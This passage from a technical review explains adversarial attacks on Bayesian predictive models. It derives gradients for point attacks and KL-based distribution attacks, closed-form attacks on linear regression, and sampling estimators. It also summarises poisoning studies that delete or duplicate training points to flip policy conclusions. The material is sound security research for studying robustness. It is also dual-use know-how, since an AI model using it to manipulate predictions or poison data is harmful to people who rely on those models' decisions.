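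Entropy has a similar problem. It is the expected value of g = −log π(y|x′,D), which contains the PPD itself, and the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Arce and colleagues avoid the logarithm in their experiments by using a g that turns a class label into a vector with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others, so μ(x′) is the vector of class probabilities. To raise the entropy, they set every entry of G* to 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

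An attack that reaches the uniform target also maximises the entropy. If it falls short, the distance to the target is only a rough guide to the entropy. With three classes, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) are closer to uniform than (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) but have lower entropy (0.69 against 0.85).

### Deriving the gradient

By the chain rule, for a g that returns a single number,

∇J(x′) = 2(μ(x′) − G*) ∇μ(x′)

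The difference μ(x′) − G* is easy to estimate by sampling. The harder part is ∇μ(x′), the response of the expected value to each input. Written out in full,

μ(x′) = ∫∫ g(x′,y) π(y|x′,γ) π(γ|D) dy dγ

The altered input appears in g and in the likelihood, but not in the posterior. If the gradient can move inside the integral, the product rule gives two terms, π∇g and g∇π. A program can estimate the first by drawing outcomes from the likelihood π and averaging ∇g. It can't sample from ∇π, which takes negative values and integrates to zero. The log-derivative identity solves this:

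∇π(y|x′,γ) = π(y|x′,γ) ∇log π(y|x′,γ)

Now the likelihood multiplies both terms, and

∇μ(x′) = E[∇g(x′,y) + g(x′,y) ∇log π(y|x′,γ)]

where γ comes from the posterior and y from the candidate model with parameters γ. This is Proposition 1 of Arce and colleagues. The identity itself is old. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, survey its uses and call the result the score-function estimator. It needs no derivative of g with respect to y, so it also works for thresholds, where g jumps.

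Linear regression provides a check. For the predicted mean, g = y and ∇g = 0. With normal noise, ∇log π is (y − x′·β)β/σ². Given β, the average of y(y − x′·β) is σ², so the average of y∇log π is β. Averaging over the posterior gives μ_n, which is the gradient of the predicted mean x′·μ_n.

The formula uses the log-likelihood of one candidate model at a time, not the logarithm of the posterior average. For a classifier, let g be 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, so that μ(x′) is the averaged probability of the correct class. Lowering μ(x′) raises the loss of the averaged prediction, which Feng and colleagues recommend attacking. A point attack therefore avoids the mistake of attacking the average of the models' losses.

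Proposition 1 has three conditions, which together allow the gradient to move inside the integral:

- The product of g and the likelihood has a finite integral at every allowed input.
- This product is differentiable in the input for almost every outcome and parameter value.
- A single function with a finite integral bounds the size of its gradient at all allowed inputs.

Mohamed and colleagues show that the score-function formula can give a gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose y is uniform between 0 and θ, and the attacker controls θ. The mean is θ/2, so its slope with respect to θ is +½. The formula gives −½ because it omits the effect of θ on the upper limit. An attacker who used it would move the input in the wrong direction.

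Strictly speaking, the wine example violates the first condition. For a normal outcome, the expected value of exp(y²/100) is finite only if the variance is below 50, but Arce and colleagues give the noise variance a gamma prior, which has no upper limit. This hardly matters in practice. The quality scores run from 3 to 8, so the posterior gives almost no weight to variances above 50, and a sampler is very unlikely to draw one.

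### The attack as a loop

Algorithm 1 of Arce and colleagues turns the gradient into an attack. It starts from the unaltered input and repeats these steps a fixed number of times:

1. Draw N parameter values from the posterior and, for each, an outcome y at the current x′. Average g over these draws to estimate μ(x′).
2. Draw M new pairs of parameters and outcomes. Average ∇g + g∇log π over them to estimate ∇μ(x′).
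3. Multiply the estimated difference from the target by the estimated gradient and by 2.
4. Move x′ against the result, scaled by a learning rate η.
5. If x′ has left the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point.

Step 2 uses separate draws because a product of two independent estimates is right on average if each estimate is, but this fails when both use the same draws. Suppose the coefficients are known, the predicted mean is 2, the target is 3 and the noise variance is 1. The slope of J with respect to the predicted mean is then −2, so the attacker should raise the mean. If both estimates use the same single draw, the average result is +2, which would move the attack away from its target. This bias shrinks as the number of shared draws grows, but independent draws remove it altogether. Mohamed and colleagues explain that unbiased gradient estimates guarantee that stochastic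 optimisation converges.

Unlike the standard form of PGD, Algorithm 1 uses the gradient itself and not just its sign, so its steps get smaller as the prediction approaches the target. The gradient is also zero wherever μ(x′) is flat, so the attack can stall before it reaches the target. The section on computing the attacks covers sampling, including how noisy the estimates are and whether other estimators do better.

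### Exact solutions for linear regression

In Bayesian linear regression, the attacker can find the best attack on the predicted mean without sampling. Changing the input by r = x′ − x changes the predicted mean by μ_n·r. The attacker wants a shift of α = G* − x·μ_n, and so chooses r to bring μ_n·r as close to α as the budget allows.

For an L2 budget, the largest possible shift is ε‖μ_n‖₂, and the attacker achieves it by moving parallel to μ_n. The target is therefore reachable only if

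|G* − x·μ_n| ≤ ε‖μ_n‖₂

and the shortest change that reaches it is

r = α μ_n / ‖μ_n‖₂²

If no change of length ε or less reaches the target, the best change has length ε and points along μ_n when α is positive, or in the opposite direction when α is negative.

For budgets in other norms, the dual norm of μ_n replaces ‖μ_n‖₂. It is the largest shift in the prediction that a change of size 1 can produce. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) notes that the L2 norm is its own dual and that the L1 norm is the dual of the max-norm. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker can therefore reach the target if |α| ≤ ε‖μ_n‖₁. The attacker changes every input by the same amount, |α|/‖μ_n‖₁, in the direction that moves the prediction towards the target. If the target is out of reach, the attacker changes every input by the full ε, which is an FGSM step.

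*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reaches the same limit for a different attacker, who only wants to maximize the prediction error. If the original error is e, the largest squared error within a budget δ is (|e| + δ‖β‖)², where ‖β‖ is the dual norm of the fitted coefficients.

None of these formulas includes the posterior's spread. Attacking the predicted mean of a Bayesian linear model is the same as attacking an ordinary linear model with coefficients μ_n, even when the noise variance is unknown and the PPD is a Student's t-distribution. A prior centred on zero shrinks μ_n, which reduces how far an attacker can shift the prediction with a given budget. Ridge regression, a standard non-Bayesian method, shrinks the coefficients in the same way.

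A defender may not know the attacker's target. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, point out that a probability distribution over targets implies one over perturbations. If the attacker has an L2 budget and every plausible target is reachable, these perturbations lie on one line parallel to μ_n.

### A worked example

This example is based on the synthetic tests of Arce and colleagues, which used two inputs, true coefficients of −1 and 2, a noise variance of 1 and a target mean of 3. Suppose ten training points give μ_n = (−1, 2) and Λ_n = 11·I, where I is the identity matrix. (With so few points, the prior would normally pull μ_n slightly towards zero, but round numbers simplify the arithmetic.) The attacker starts from x = (0.43, 0.33).

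The predicted mean is −0.43 + 0.66 = 0.23, so the attacker wants a shift of α = 2.77. The length of μ_n is √5 = 2.24, and an L2 change of 2.77/2.24 = 1.24 is enough. The change is

r = (2.77/5) × (−1, 2) = (−0.55, 1.11)

so x′ is about (−0.12, 1.44), where the predicted mean is 3. With a budget of only 1, the attacker would move in the same direction and raise the mean to 2.47.

Gradient descent finds the same solution. At the starting point the exact gradient of J is 2 × (0.23 − 3) × (−1, 2) = (5.54, −11.08). With a learning rate of 0.05, one step leads to (0.15, 0.88), where the mean is about 1.6. Each further step halves the remaining distance to the target. Algorithm 1 follows this path with random errors, because it estimates the gradient from samples.

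The choice of norm changes which inputs the attacker alters:

| Norm of the budget | Smallest ε that reaches a mean of 3 | Altered input | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.24 | (−0.12, 1.44) | 1.19 |
| L∞ | 0.92 | (−0.49, 1.25) | 1.16 |
| L1 | 1.39 | (0.43, 1.72) | 1.28 |

Under the L1 budget, the attacker changes only the second input, which has the larger coefficient.

The attacker did not target the variance, but it rises from 1.03 in all three cases because the altered inputs lie further from the centre of the training data. Any input with a predicted mean of 3 is at least 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 from the origin and so has a variance of at least 1.16, which makes some increase unavoidable here.

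With a budget above that minimum, an attacker can choose among many inputs that have the same predicted mean but different variances, because moving the input at right angles to μ_n does not change the predicted mean. For example, with an L2 budget of 2, the attacker can reach (1.28, 2.14), which also has a predicted mean of 3 but a variance of 1.57. The point objective J is zero at both this input and (−0.12, 1.44), so it does not favor either one.

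## Attacks on the whole predictive distribution, and how the two goals differ

A point attack targets one expected value and does not control the rest of the predictive distribution. In a distribution attack, the attacker chooses a full target distribution π_A(y) and searches for the allowed input whose PPD is closest to it. For example, the target could have the same mean as the prediction without an attack but four times the variance, so that the model appears uncertain.

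### The objective

Arce and colleagues measure closeness by the KL divergence, with the target as its first argument:

minimise KL(π_A ‖ π(y|x′,D)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Written out, the divergence is

E_A[log π_A(y)] − E_A[log π(y|x′,D)]

where E_A is the average over outcomes drawn from the target. The first term does not contain x′, so the attacker only has to maximise the second average. This is maximum likelihood with the roles changed. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the observed outcomes probable, and the attacker looks for an input that makes invented outcomes probable.

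The attacker therefore needs only samples from the target distribution to run the attack. If the arguments were reversed, the samples would come from the PPD, which changes with x′, and the attacker would also need a formula for the target's density.

The order of the arguments also determines which errors produce the largest divergence. For normal distributions with equal means, a PPD with one hundredth of the target's variance has a divergence of 47, while a PPD with a hundred times the target's variance has a divergence of 1.8. The narrow PPD gives almost no density to outcomes that are common under the target, whereas the wide one covers them. The divergence is therefore steeper at the start of an attack that inflates a model's uncertainty than at the start of one that deflates it.

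### Deriving the gradient

The PPD at a given outcome y is an average over the posterior, E_γ[π(y|x′,γ)]. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument, so

∇KL = −E_A[ E_γ[∇π(y|x′,γ)] / E_γ[π(y|x′,γ)] ]

This is Proposition 2 of Arce and colleagues, which gives four conditions under which the gradient can move inside both averages. The log of the PPD must have a finite average under the target, and it must have a gradient in x′ for almost every y. A single function with a finite integral must bound that gradient at all inputs. The likelihood must satisfy a similar bound over the posterior.

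The first condition rules out some targets. If the PPD is normal, −log π(y|x′,D) grows with the square of y, so its average is infinite under any target with infinite variance, such as a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. The distance to the target is then infinite for every input, so the attacker has no finite objective to minimise.

The log-derivative identity from the point attack turns ∇π into π∇log π, so the ratio becomes a weighted average of the gradients ∇log π(y|x′,γ), with each candidate model weighted in proportion to π(y|x′,γ). By Bayes' rule, these are the weights that the posterior would have if the model had also been trained on the invented outcome y at x′.

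The point attack draws outcomes from the model at the current x′, while this attack draws them from the fixed target. The drawback is the posterior average in the denominator, because a ratio of two sample averages is biased. The next section addresses this bias.

### Normal predictions

In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, write m = x′·μ_n and v = σ² + x′ᵀΛ_n⁻¹x′ for the mean and variance of the normal PPD. For a normal target with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², the earlier formula for two normal distributions gives

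KL = ½ log(v/σ_A²) + [σ_A² + (μ_A − m)²]/(2v) − ½

Only the target's mean μ_A and variance σ_A² matter here, even if the target is not normal, because the average of −log π(y|x′,D) under any target is ½ log(2πv) + [σ_A² + (μ_A − m)²]/(2v). A target with two separate peaks therefore leads to the same attack as a normal target with the same mean and variance.

Differentiating the closed form gives

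∇KL = [(m − μ_A)/v] μ_n + [(v − σ_A² − (m − μ_A)²)/v²] Λ_n⁻¹x′

When the attacker descends this gradient, the first term moves the mean towards μ_A, and the second moves the variance towards σ_A² + (μ_A − m)², which exceeds the target's variance as long as the mean is off target. If the attacker cannot move the mean all the way to μ_A, the model therefore ends up less certain than the attacker specified, provided the budget allows the change in variance. Reversing the arguments of the divergence would remove this effect, since the best variance would then be σ_A² whatever the mean.

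### Why the problem is not convex

In this model, the point attack on the mean is a convex problem because J is the square of a linear function of x′. The distribution attack is non-convex, which Arce and colleagues attribute to the second term of the closed form, a quotient of two quadratic functions of the input. They recommend methods for constrained non-convex problems.

The two-covariate example of the point attack shows the difficulty. In that example, μ_n is (−1, 2), Λ_n is 11·I and the noise variance is 1. The attacker starts from x = (0.43, 0.33), where the PPD has mean 0.23 and variance 1.03, and now wants to keep the same mean but quadruple the variance to 4.11.

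Two inputs, (5.18, 2.71) and (−5.27, −2.52), reproduce this target exactly. Both have a predicted mean of 0.23, and they lie far from the training data on opposite sides. At their midpoint, (−0.05, 0.09), the mean is still 0.23, but the variance is close to its minimum and the divergence is 0.85. The divergence is therefore not convex in the input, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

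With a limited budget, the result depends on the direction in which the attacker moves the input. Within an L2 budget of 2, the objective has two local minima, 0.32 in one direction and 0.60 in the other. Gradient descent from the unaltered input reaches the lower one, because that input is already slightly on that side of the midpoint. A random starting point may lead to the higher one, so an attacker should try several starting points and keep the best result.

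### Only some distributions are within reach

The attacker chooses only the input, so they can reach only the PPDs that the trained model produces for some allowed x′. With two covariates, these PPDs form at most a two-parameter family, however complex the target is. The smallest achievable divergence is zero only if the target belongs to this family.

In the linear model every reachable PPD is normal, and its variance cannot fall below σ². The mean restricts it further. Among all inputs with predicted mean m, the smallest possible variance is

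σ² + m²/(μ_nᵀΛ_nμ_n)

which is 1 + m²/55 in the example. An attacker who wants a quarter of the original variance can move from 1.03 only to about 1.00, and the divergence falls only from 0.32 to 0.31. Making this model look much more certain is impossible at any budget.

The attacker can raise the variance, but only by moving the input a long way. To keep the mean unchanged, the attacker moves it at right angles to μ_n, in the direction (2, 1)/√5. The table shows the effect for ten training points (Λ_n = 11·I) and for 700 (Λ_n = 701·I), with the same μ_n. The target variance is four times the starting variance in both cases.

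| Distance moved | Variance, 10 points | KL, 10 points | Variance, 700 points | KL, 700 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 5.3 | 4.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.74 |

With ten training points, a move of 2 removes more than half of the divergence, but reaching the full variance takes a move of 5.3. With 700 points, it would take a move of about 45, which is too far for the attack to work in practice. A better search would not change these figures, because moving at right angles to μ_n is almost exactly optimal for an L2 budget of 2. Arce and colleagues also fell short of the target when they ran the attack from the same starting point on a model with ten training points. They attribute this to the starting point lying inside the training data, where epistemic uncertainty is low.

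A long move is also easy to detect. The covariates in this example are standard normal, so about 4% of genuine inputs lie at least as far from the centre as the input does after a move of 2. Only about one in 26 million lie as far out as the input does after the move of 5.3 that reaches the target, so a simple check on the inputs would catch that attack.

These limits come partly from the linear model. If the noise variance depends on the input, the minimum predictive variance changes with x′. In a network with constant noise and hidden units that level off for large inputs, as tanh units do, the epistemic variance of the output is bounded, so the attacker cannot reach some wide target distributions however far they move the input.

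### What each goal fixes and leaves free

The point attack left a choice open in the earlier example. With a target mean of 3 and an L2 budget of 2, the attacker could stop at either of two inputs with the same mean but different variances. A distribution attack with a target mean of 3 and a target variance of 4.11 tells them apart:

| Input | Mean | Variance | Point objective J | KL from the target |
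|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.43, 0.33), unaltered | 0.23 | 1.03 | 7.67 | 4.54 |
| (−0.12, 1.44) | 3 | 1.19 | 0 | 0.61 |
| (1.28, 2.14) | 3 | 1.57 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last input is very nearly the best that the distribution attacker can do within this budget.

This extra control matters only if the victim uses more than the predicted mean, because an attack that changes only the variance has no effect on someone who reports or acts on the mean alone. Suppose a system refers a case to an expert when the variance exceeds 1.5. It would refer the input reached above by moving 2 units at right angles to μ_n, but not the input reached by the shortest change that raises the mean to 3, where the variance is 1.19.

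Decisions about rare events also depend on the spread. At the unaltered input, the probability that y exceeds 3 is 0.3%. The 2-unit shift in the input raises this probability to 1.4% without changing the mean, which is enough to trigger a precaution that someone takes when the probability reaches 1%.

But an attacker who cares only about this precaution doesn't need to specify a whole distribution, because a single number determines the decision. A point attack on the probability itself would shift the mean from 0.23 to about 0.77 with a move of only 0.24. The distribution attack needs eight times the distance for the same 1.4% because it also has to hold the mean in place.

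The point attacker must know which number that is, and for a decision this means knowing the victim's utility function. A distribution attacker does not need this knowledge if the PPD comes close enough to the target. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is k, no event's probability under the PPD differs from its probability under the target by more than √(k/2). For k = 0.02 the bound is 0.1, so expected utilities differ by at most 0.1 times the range of the utility. The PPD then leads to the same decision as the target whenever the best option's expected utility under the target is far enough above the others'. At k = 0.32, which the attacker reached with a budget of 2, the bound is 0.4 and guarantees very little.

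Having to choose a target distribution can also be a drawback. An attacker who wants to make a regression model's predictions more uncertain must choose a target mean as well as a target variance. If the attack can't reach the target, the divergence determines the trade-off between errors in the mean and errors in the variance, and the result may not be what the attacker wanted. In a test with strongly correlated covariates, Arce and colleagues aimed to raise the variance without changing the mean, but the attack also shifted the mean.

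### Classifiers: one target, two distance measures

For a classifier with K classes, much of this contrast disappears. As the section on point attacks explained, the expected value of a label coded as zeros and a single 1 is the vector of class probabilities p(x′). Those probabilities are the entire PPD. A point attack that targets all of them with a vector G* = q therefore has the same goal as a distribution attack with target q. The two differ only in how they measure the distance:

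J = Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² and KL = Σ_k q_k log(q_k/p_k)

Both are zero exactly when p equals q. (A point attack on a single expected value, such as an expected cost, still leaves most of the probabilities free when there are many classes.)

Away from the target, the two measures can rank predictions differently. In the earlier three-class example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) was closer to the uniform distribution in squared distance than (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). The KL divergence from uniform reverses this order. It is 0.25 for (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) and infinite for (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the latter gives zero probability to a class that has probability 1/3 under the target.

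The more practical difference is in the gradients:

∇J = 2 Σ_k (p_k − q_k) ∇p_k and ∇KL = −Σ_k (q_k/p_k) ∇p_k

A confident classifier has tiny gradients ∇p_k, because the softmax is almost flat when one class has nearly all the probability. This makes the gradient of the squared distance tiny too. The KL gradient divides each ∇p_k by p_k, which cancels this effect for the improbable classes.

Suppose there are two classes and the target is 50–50. Let z be the difference between the two classes' raw scores in a single network, so that the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of J in z is then 4(p − ½)p(1 − p), and the slope of the KL divergence is p − ½.

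| Probability of the first class | Slope of J | Slope of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.400 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.499 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000002 | 0.500 |

At 99.9% confidence, the KL slope is 250 times as large as the slope of J. Gradient descent on J with a fixed learning rate would hardly move from such a starting point. The same holds for a Bayesian network if all the sampled networks are confident in the same class. If a few are less sure, dividing by the average probability gives them most of the weight, so the attacker follows their gradients.

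The size of the gradient matters less for FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. With two classes, the gradients of J and of the KL divergence always point the same way, so FGSM would produce the same altered input from both in exact arithmetic. Rounding can cause problems with either objective. If the computer rounds the leading probability to exactly 1, the gradient is lost and taking the logarithm cannot recover it. Feng and colleagues corrected this problem by rescaling the scores.

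The flat slope of J probably explains part of what Arce and colleagues saw on images (see the section on classifiers). The distribution attack did better than the point attack on handwritten digits, where the network starts out confident, and about as well on unfamiliar letters.

A target that puts all its probability on one class k leads back to a familiar attack. Every term of the divergence vanishes except one, and

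KL = −log p_k(x′)

This is the cross-entropy loss for class k, which attackers of ordinary networks minimise to get a particular wrong label. The probability p_k inside the logarithm is averaged over the posterior, so the attacker uses the loss of the averaged prediction, as Feng and colleagues recommend. The distribution attack thus extends the standard targeted attack from single labels to any mixture of labels.

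An attacker who wants a classifier to be confident, but does not care in which class, still has to choose a target class. The class that is already most probable is the natural choice, but high confidence might be easier to achieve in another.

### Target distributions in data poisoning

Work on poisoning attacks has examined in more depth how much an attacker should specify. These attacks alter the training data, not the query, so their target is a distribution over the model's parameters. The numerical results do not carry over to evasion attacks, but the objectives are closely related to those above.

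Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, give every training point a whole-number weight. A weight of 0 deletes the point, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it. The attacker can make at most B changes in total, and chooses them to minimise the KL divergence from a target posterior to the resulting posterior, with the target again as the first argument. They chose this direction because it requires only samples from the target.

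The poisoner's problem is convex if the weights may take fractional values. The logarithm of the weighted likelihood is linear in the weights, so the matrix of second derivatives of the objective is a covariance matrix, which is always positive semidefinite. The poisoner still has to round the weights to whole numbers, which can make a good solution worse. An evasion attacker's problem is not convex in general, because the way x′ enters the likelihood depends on the model.

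In a trial of microcredit with 16,560 Mexican businesses, the posterior mean of the effect on profits was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval included zero. Carreau and colleagues made 20 deletions and duplications in the data, which raised the mean to 6.28 and shifted the interval to between 0.02 and 12.43. A policymaker who checks whether the interval includes zero would now conclude that the loans raise profits.

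The same trial shows how targeting the full posterior can limit an attack's effect on the mean. Deleting one extreme business from the treated group would have noticeably raised the estimated effect. But when Carreau and colleagues allowed a single deletion and set a moderate target, the attack removed a different business and raised the mean only to −3.67. Deleting the outlier would also have lowered the estimated noise, which the target posterior held near its original value. The deletion became worthwhile only when the target for the effect was far more extreme.

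Here too, uncertainty was easier to raise than to lower. In a simulated regression with 100 points, 25 changes doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope. When the goal was to lower it, 35 or more changes cut it by only about a quarter and also moved the mean away from its original value.

### Matching only chosen moments

Naveiro and colleagues, whose method for targeting a decision appeared in the section on point attacks, also delete and duplicate training points, but they replace the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference between a function's expected values under two distributions, taken over a chosen class of functions. A kernel k(θ, θ′), which measures how similar two parameter values are, defines the class.

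The choice of kernel decides how much of the target the attacker has to specify. With the common RBF kernel, under which similarity fades with distance, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the kernel is instead a sum of products of chosen features, k(θ, θ′) = Σ_j h_j(θ)h_j(θ′), then

MMD² = Σ_j (E_A[h_j] − E_w[h_j])²

where E_w is the average under the poisoned posterior. The attacker needs to specify only the expected values of the features. This is the objective J of a point attack with several expected values, so the MMD connects the two kinds of attack. The cost is that the problem is in general no longer convex, even with fractional weights.

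When the target is a decision, the features are the differences in utility between the action the attacker wants and each alternative. Naveiro and colleagues tested this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs treatment, which costs 2,000. The expected health cost without treatment was 2,188, so treatment was the better choice. The attacker could delete only data from homes in other counties, but this still affected the prediction for Lake County because the model shares information between counties. Deleting six homes was not enough to reverse the decision, but deleting seven lowered the expected health cost to 1,976, below the cost of treatment.

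They also extend the method to continuous decisions, such as how much to order. If the expected utility is smooth and has a single peak, the action the attacker wants is optimal exactly when the average slope of the utility at that action is zero. The attacker therefore uses the slope as the feature and sets its target to zero. For the supermarket in the section on point attacks, this is the quantile condition derived there.

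### Moments against the full posterior

Naveiro and colleagues compared the two kernels on a simulated regression with 200 training points and two covariates correlated at 0.8. The attacker wanted to move the posterior mean of the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, the moment attack reached this target but also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. The RBF attack, whose target kept everything else at its original value, moved the first coefficient only to about 0.5 and left the second near −0.6.

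The difference comes from the correlation between the covariates. When two covariates nearly duplicate each other, the data determine a combination of their coefficients well but each coefficient poorly, so the posterior is a narrow ridge. The moment attack moves the posterior along this ridge, but the target of the full-distribution attack lies off it, and reweighting the data can move the posterior only part of the way there. At a correlation of 0.2, the two attacks performed similarly.

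Attacks on the posterior variance gave a similar result. The clean variance of the first coefficient was 0.014 and the target was 0.5. The moment attack raised the variance to 0.28 and kept the mean within about 0.15 of its original value, while the RBF attack raised the variance to 0.15. Part of the gap came from how the full target had to be built. Raising one variance and leaving the covariance alone also changed the target correlation between the coefficients from −0.77 to −0.13, which was not the attacker's aim.

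This burden should be lighter for an evasion attack, because its target distribution usually covers a single outcome y rather than every parameter of a model. But the attacker can also reach fewer distributions, because they can vary only the inputs.

An attacker who wants to widen a distribution without moving it can fail by targeting the mean and the average squared value, because the average square also rises when the mean moves away from zero. Naveiro and colleagues found that their attack immediately shifted the mean in this way and never raised the variance. They fixed this by targeting the average squared distance from the original mean instead.

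An evasion attacker would meet the same trap. In the two-covariate example, with y and y² as the features, the pull on y² from shifting the mean is about ten times as strong as the pull from widening the PPD. Centring the square does not solve the problem here. If s is the amount by which the variance falls short of its target and Δ is the shift in the mean, the centred objective is

Δ² + (Δ² − s)² = s² + (1 − 2s)Δ² + Δ⁴

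Shifting the mean lowers this objective whenever s is greater than ½. In the poisoning experiment s was 0.486, just below that threshold. In the example it is 3.08, and shifting the mean by 1.6 would cut the objective from 9.5 to 2.8 without widening the PPD. To prevent this, the attacker could give the error in the mean more than about six times the weight of the error in the square. The attacker could also go back to the KL divergence, which, for a normal PPD with a given variance, always rises as the mean moves away from its target.

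## Computing the attacks from posterior samples

In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the attacker has exact formulas for the gradients. For most other models, the attacker must estimate the gradients from parameter values sampled from the posterior. Gradient descent still works with noisy estimates because random errors largely cancel over many steps, but errors from bias do not cancel and can lead the attack to the wrong input.

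### Separate draws for the point attack

The gradient of the point objective is 2(μ(x′) − G*)∇μ(x′), a product of two expected values. For draw i of parameters and outcome, write gᵢ for the value of g and hᵢ for ∇g + g∇log π, whose expected value is ∇μ(x′). If the attacker averages both over the same N draws and multiplies the results, the estimate is on average

∇J(x′) + 2 Cov(g, h)/N

In the earlier example, the true slope is −2 and the covariance is 2. The average estimate of the slope is +2 with one shared draw, 0 with two, and −1.96 with 100.

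Instead of using separate draws as in Algorithm 1, an attacker can use one batch of draws for both factors and multiply each gᵢ − G* only by the hⱼ of other draws. The average over all such pairs is unbiased. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the sum over these pairs is the product of the two totals minus the N products that pair a draw with itself.

### Estimating the slope of an expected value

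The noise in the estimate comes mostly from ∇μ(x′). Algorithm 1 uses the score-function estimator from the section on point attacks, which averages ∇g + g∇log π over M draws.

The reparameterisation estimator instead writes the outcome as a function of the input and of noise that does not depend on the input. With normal noise, y = f_γ(x′) + ση, where f_γ is the prediction of the model with parameters γ and η is a standard normal variable. Once γ and η are fixed, y is an ordinary differentiable function of x′, and

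∇μ(x′) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ [∇g(x′, yᵢ) + (∂g/∂y) ∇f_γᵢ(x′)]

Both estimators are unbiased, but their variances differ greatly. For the predicted mean of a linear model, each reparameterised draw is the coefficient vector β, which contains no outcome noise. Each score-function draw is y(y − x′·β)β/σ², which multiplies β by a very noisy factor. In the two-covariate example with ten training points, each estimator's single-draw variance for the second input's slope is as follows.

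| Estimator | At the unaltered input (mean 0.23) | At the altered input (mean 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 8.7 | 49 |
| Score function, after subtracting the predicted mean from g | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Reparameterisation | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At the altered input, one reparameterised draw estimates the gradient as precisely as about 540 score-function draws. Subtracting a constant from g stops the variance of the score-function estimate from growing with the size of the prediction, and it leaves the average unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero. Arce and colleagues note that reparameterisation greatly simplifies the estimate and reduces its variance in models such as linear regression with normal noise.

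Reparameterisation needs the derivative of g with respect to y, so it fails for thresholds and class labels. In those cases the attacker can often average over the outcome exactly. For a sampled classifier, the expected value of the one-hot label is the vector of class probabilities, whose gradient can be computed with a backward pass. For a sampled regression model with normal noise, the probability that the outcome exceeds a threshold c is Φ((f_γ(x′) − c)/σ), which is also differentiable. The attacker then needs to sample only γ, because sampling labels or outcomes as well would only add variance to the gradient estimate.

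Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared the two estimators in 2020 on networks that forecast time series. These networks use each sampled value to predict the next one, so the expected value of a later outcome has no formula. In the test on S&P 500 stocks, the attack altered 241 daily prices to turn a predicted buy into a sell or the reverse. The norm measured relative changes, so a budget of 0.1 allowed a 10% change to one price or a 1% change to each of 100 prices. At that budget, the reparameterisation attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack.

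The second task was to forecast household electricity use from 168 hourly readings. With a budget of 1.0, the reparameterisation attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the samples, again outperforming the score-function attack. Each gradient in these attacks used only 50 sampled forecasts, but Dang-Nhu and colleagues used about 10,000 to decide whether a predicted return was clearly above or below the threshold. So an attacker can follow rough gradients but needs many more samples to check the result. Even with rough gradients, attacking one share-price model on a full test period took about 24 hours on one graphics card.

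When Dang-Nhu and colleagues conditioned the forecasts on a statement about the future, they used only the reparameterisation estimator, because the score-function estimator would have needed another round of sampling. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, a rate similar to that without the condition. Their estimate here divides one sample average by another, which biases it, and the distribution attack has the same problem.

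### What a fixed number of samples optimises

For an invented outcome y from the target distribution, the plain estimate of the distribution attack's gradient from M posterior draws is

g_M(y) = −Σₘ ∇π(y|x′,γₘ) / Σₘ π(y|x′,γₘ)

The numerator and the denominator are each unbiased up to the factor 1/M, which cancels, but their ratio is biased for any finite M. The ratio is also the exact gradient of the loss of a small ensemble of M models. An attacker who uses the same M at every step therefore minimises, on average,

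L_M(x′) = E[−log((1/M) Σₘ π(y|x′,γₘ))]

where y comes from the target and the γₘ from the posterior. For M = 1, the estimate is −∇log π(y|x′,γ), and L₁ is exactly the average loss. As M grows, the inner average approaches the PPD and L_M falls towards the loss of the average, which is the attacker's real objective apart from a constant.

The difference can reverse the attack. Take the two-covariate example again, with a target that has the same mean as the prediction and four times its variance. Write s² for the epistemic variance at x′. The average loss in this model is a constant plus

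[σ_A² + (μ_A − m)² + s²]/(2σ²)

which increases with s². The attacker wants to raise the model's uncertainty, but with M = 1 the descent lowers it. Each single model has a noise variance of 1 and cannot match the wide target, so the average loss is lowest when all the models agree on the target's mean. At the unaltered input, where the mean is already correct, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

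For other values of M, expanding the logarithm to second order gives the slope of L_M with respect to s² for small s². When the noise variance is 1 and the mean matches the target, the slope is ½[1 − σ_A²(1 − 1/M)].

| Posterior draws M | Slope of L_M in the epistemic variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | −0.53 |
| 10 | −1.35 |
| 100 | −1.53 |
| Unlimited | −1.55 |

A negative slope means descent raises the uncertainty, as intended. Two draws are enough to give the right direction here, and ten recover most of the slope. The bias matters more later in the attack, when the true gradient shrinks towards zero near the target and the sampled models' predictions differ more.

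In *Unbiased MLMC Stochastic Gradient-Based Optimization of Bayesian Experimental Designs*, Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020) studied the same ratio for the problem of choosing the experiment expected to reveal the most about unknown parameters. They prove, under conditions discussed below, that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M. In a test problem where the best design is known to be about 1.05, they started the search at 1.5. The search moved away from the best design with M = 1 and hardly moved with M = 2. With larger values of M, up to 64, it approached the best design at first but then settled elsewhere.

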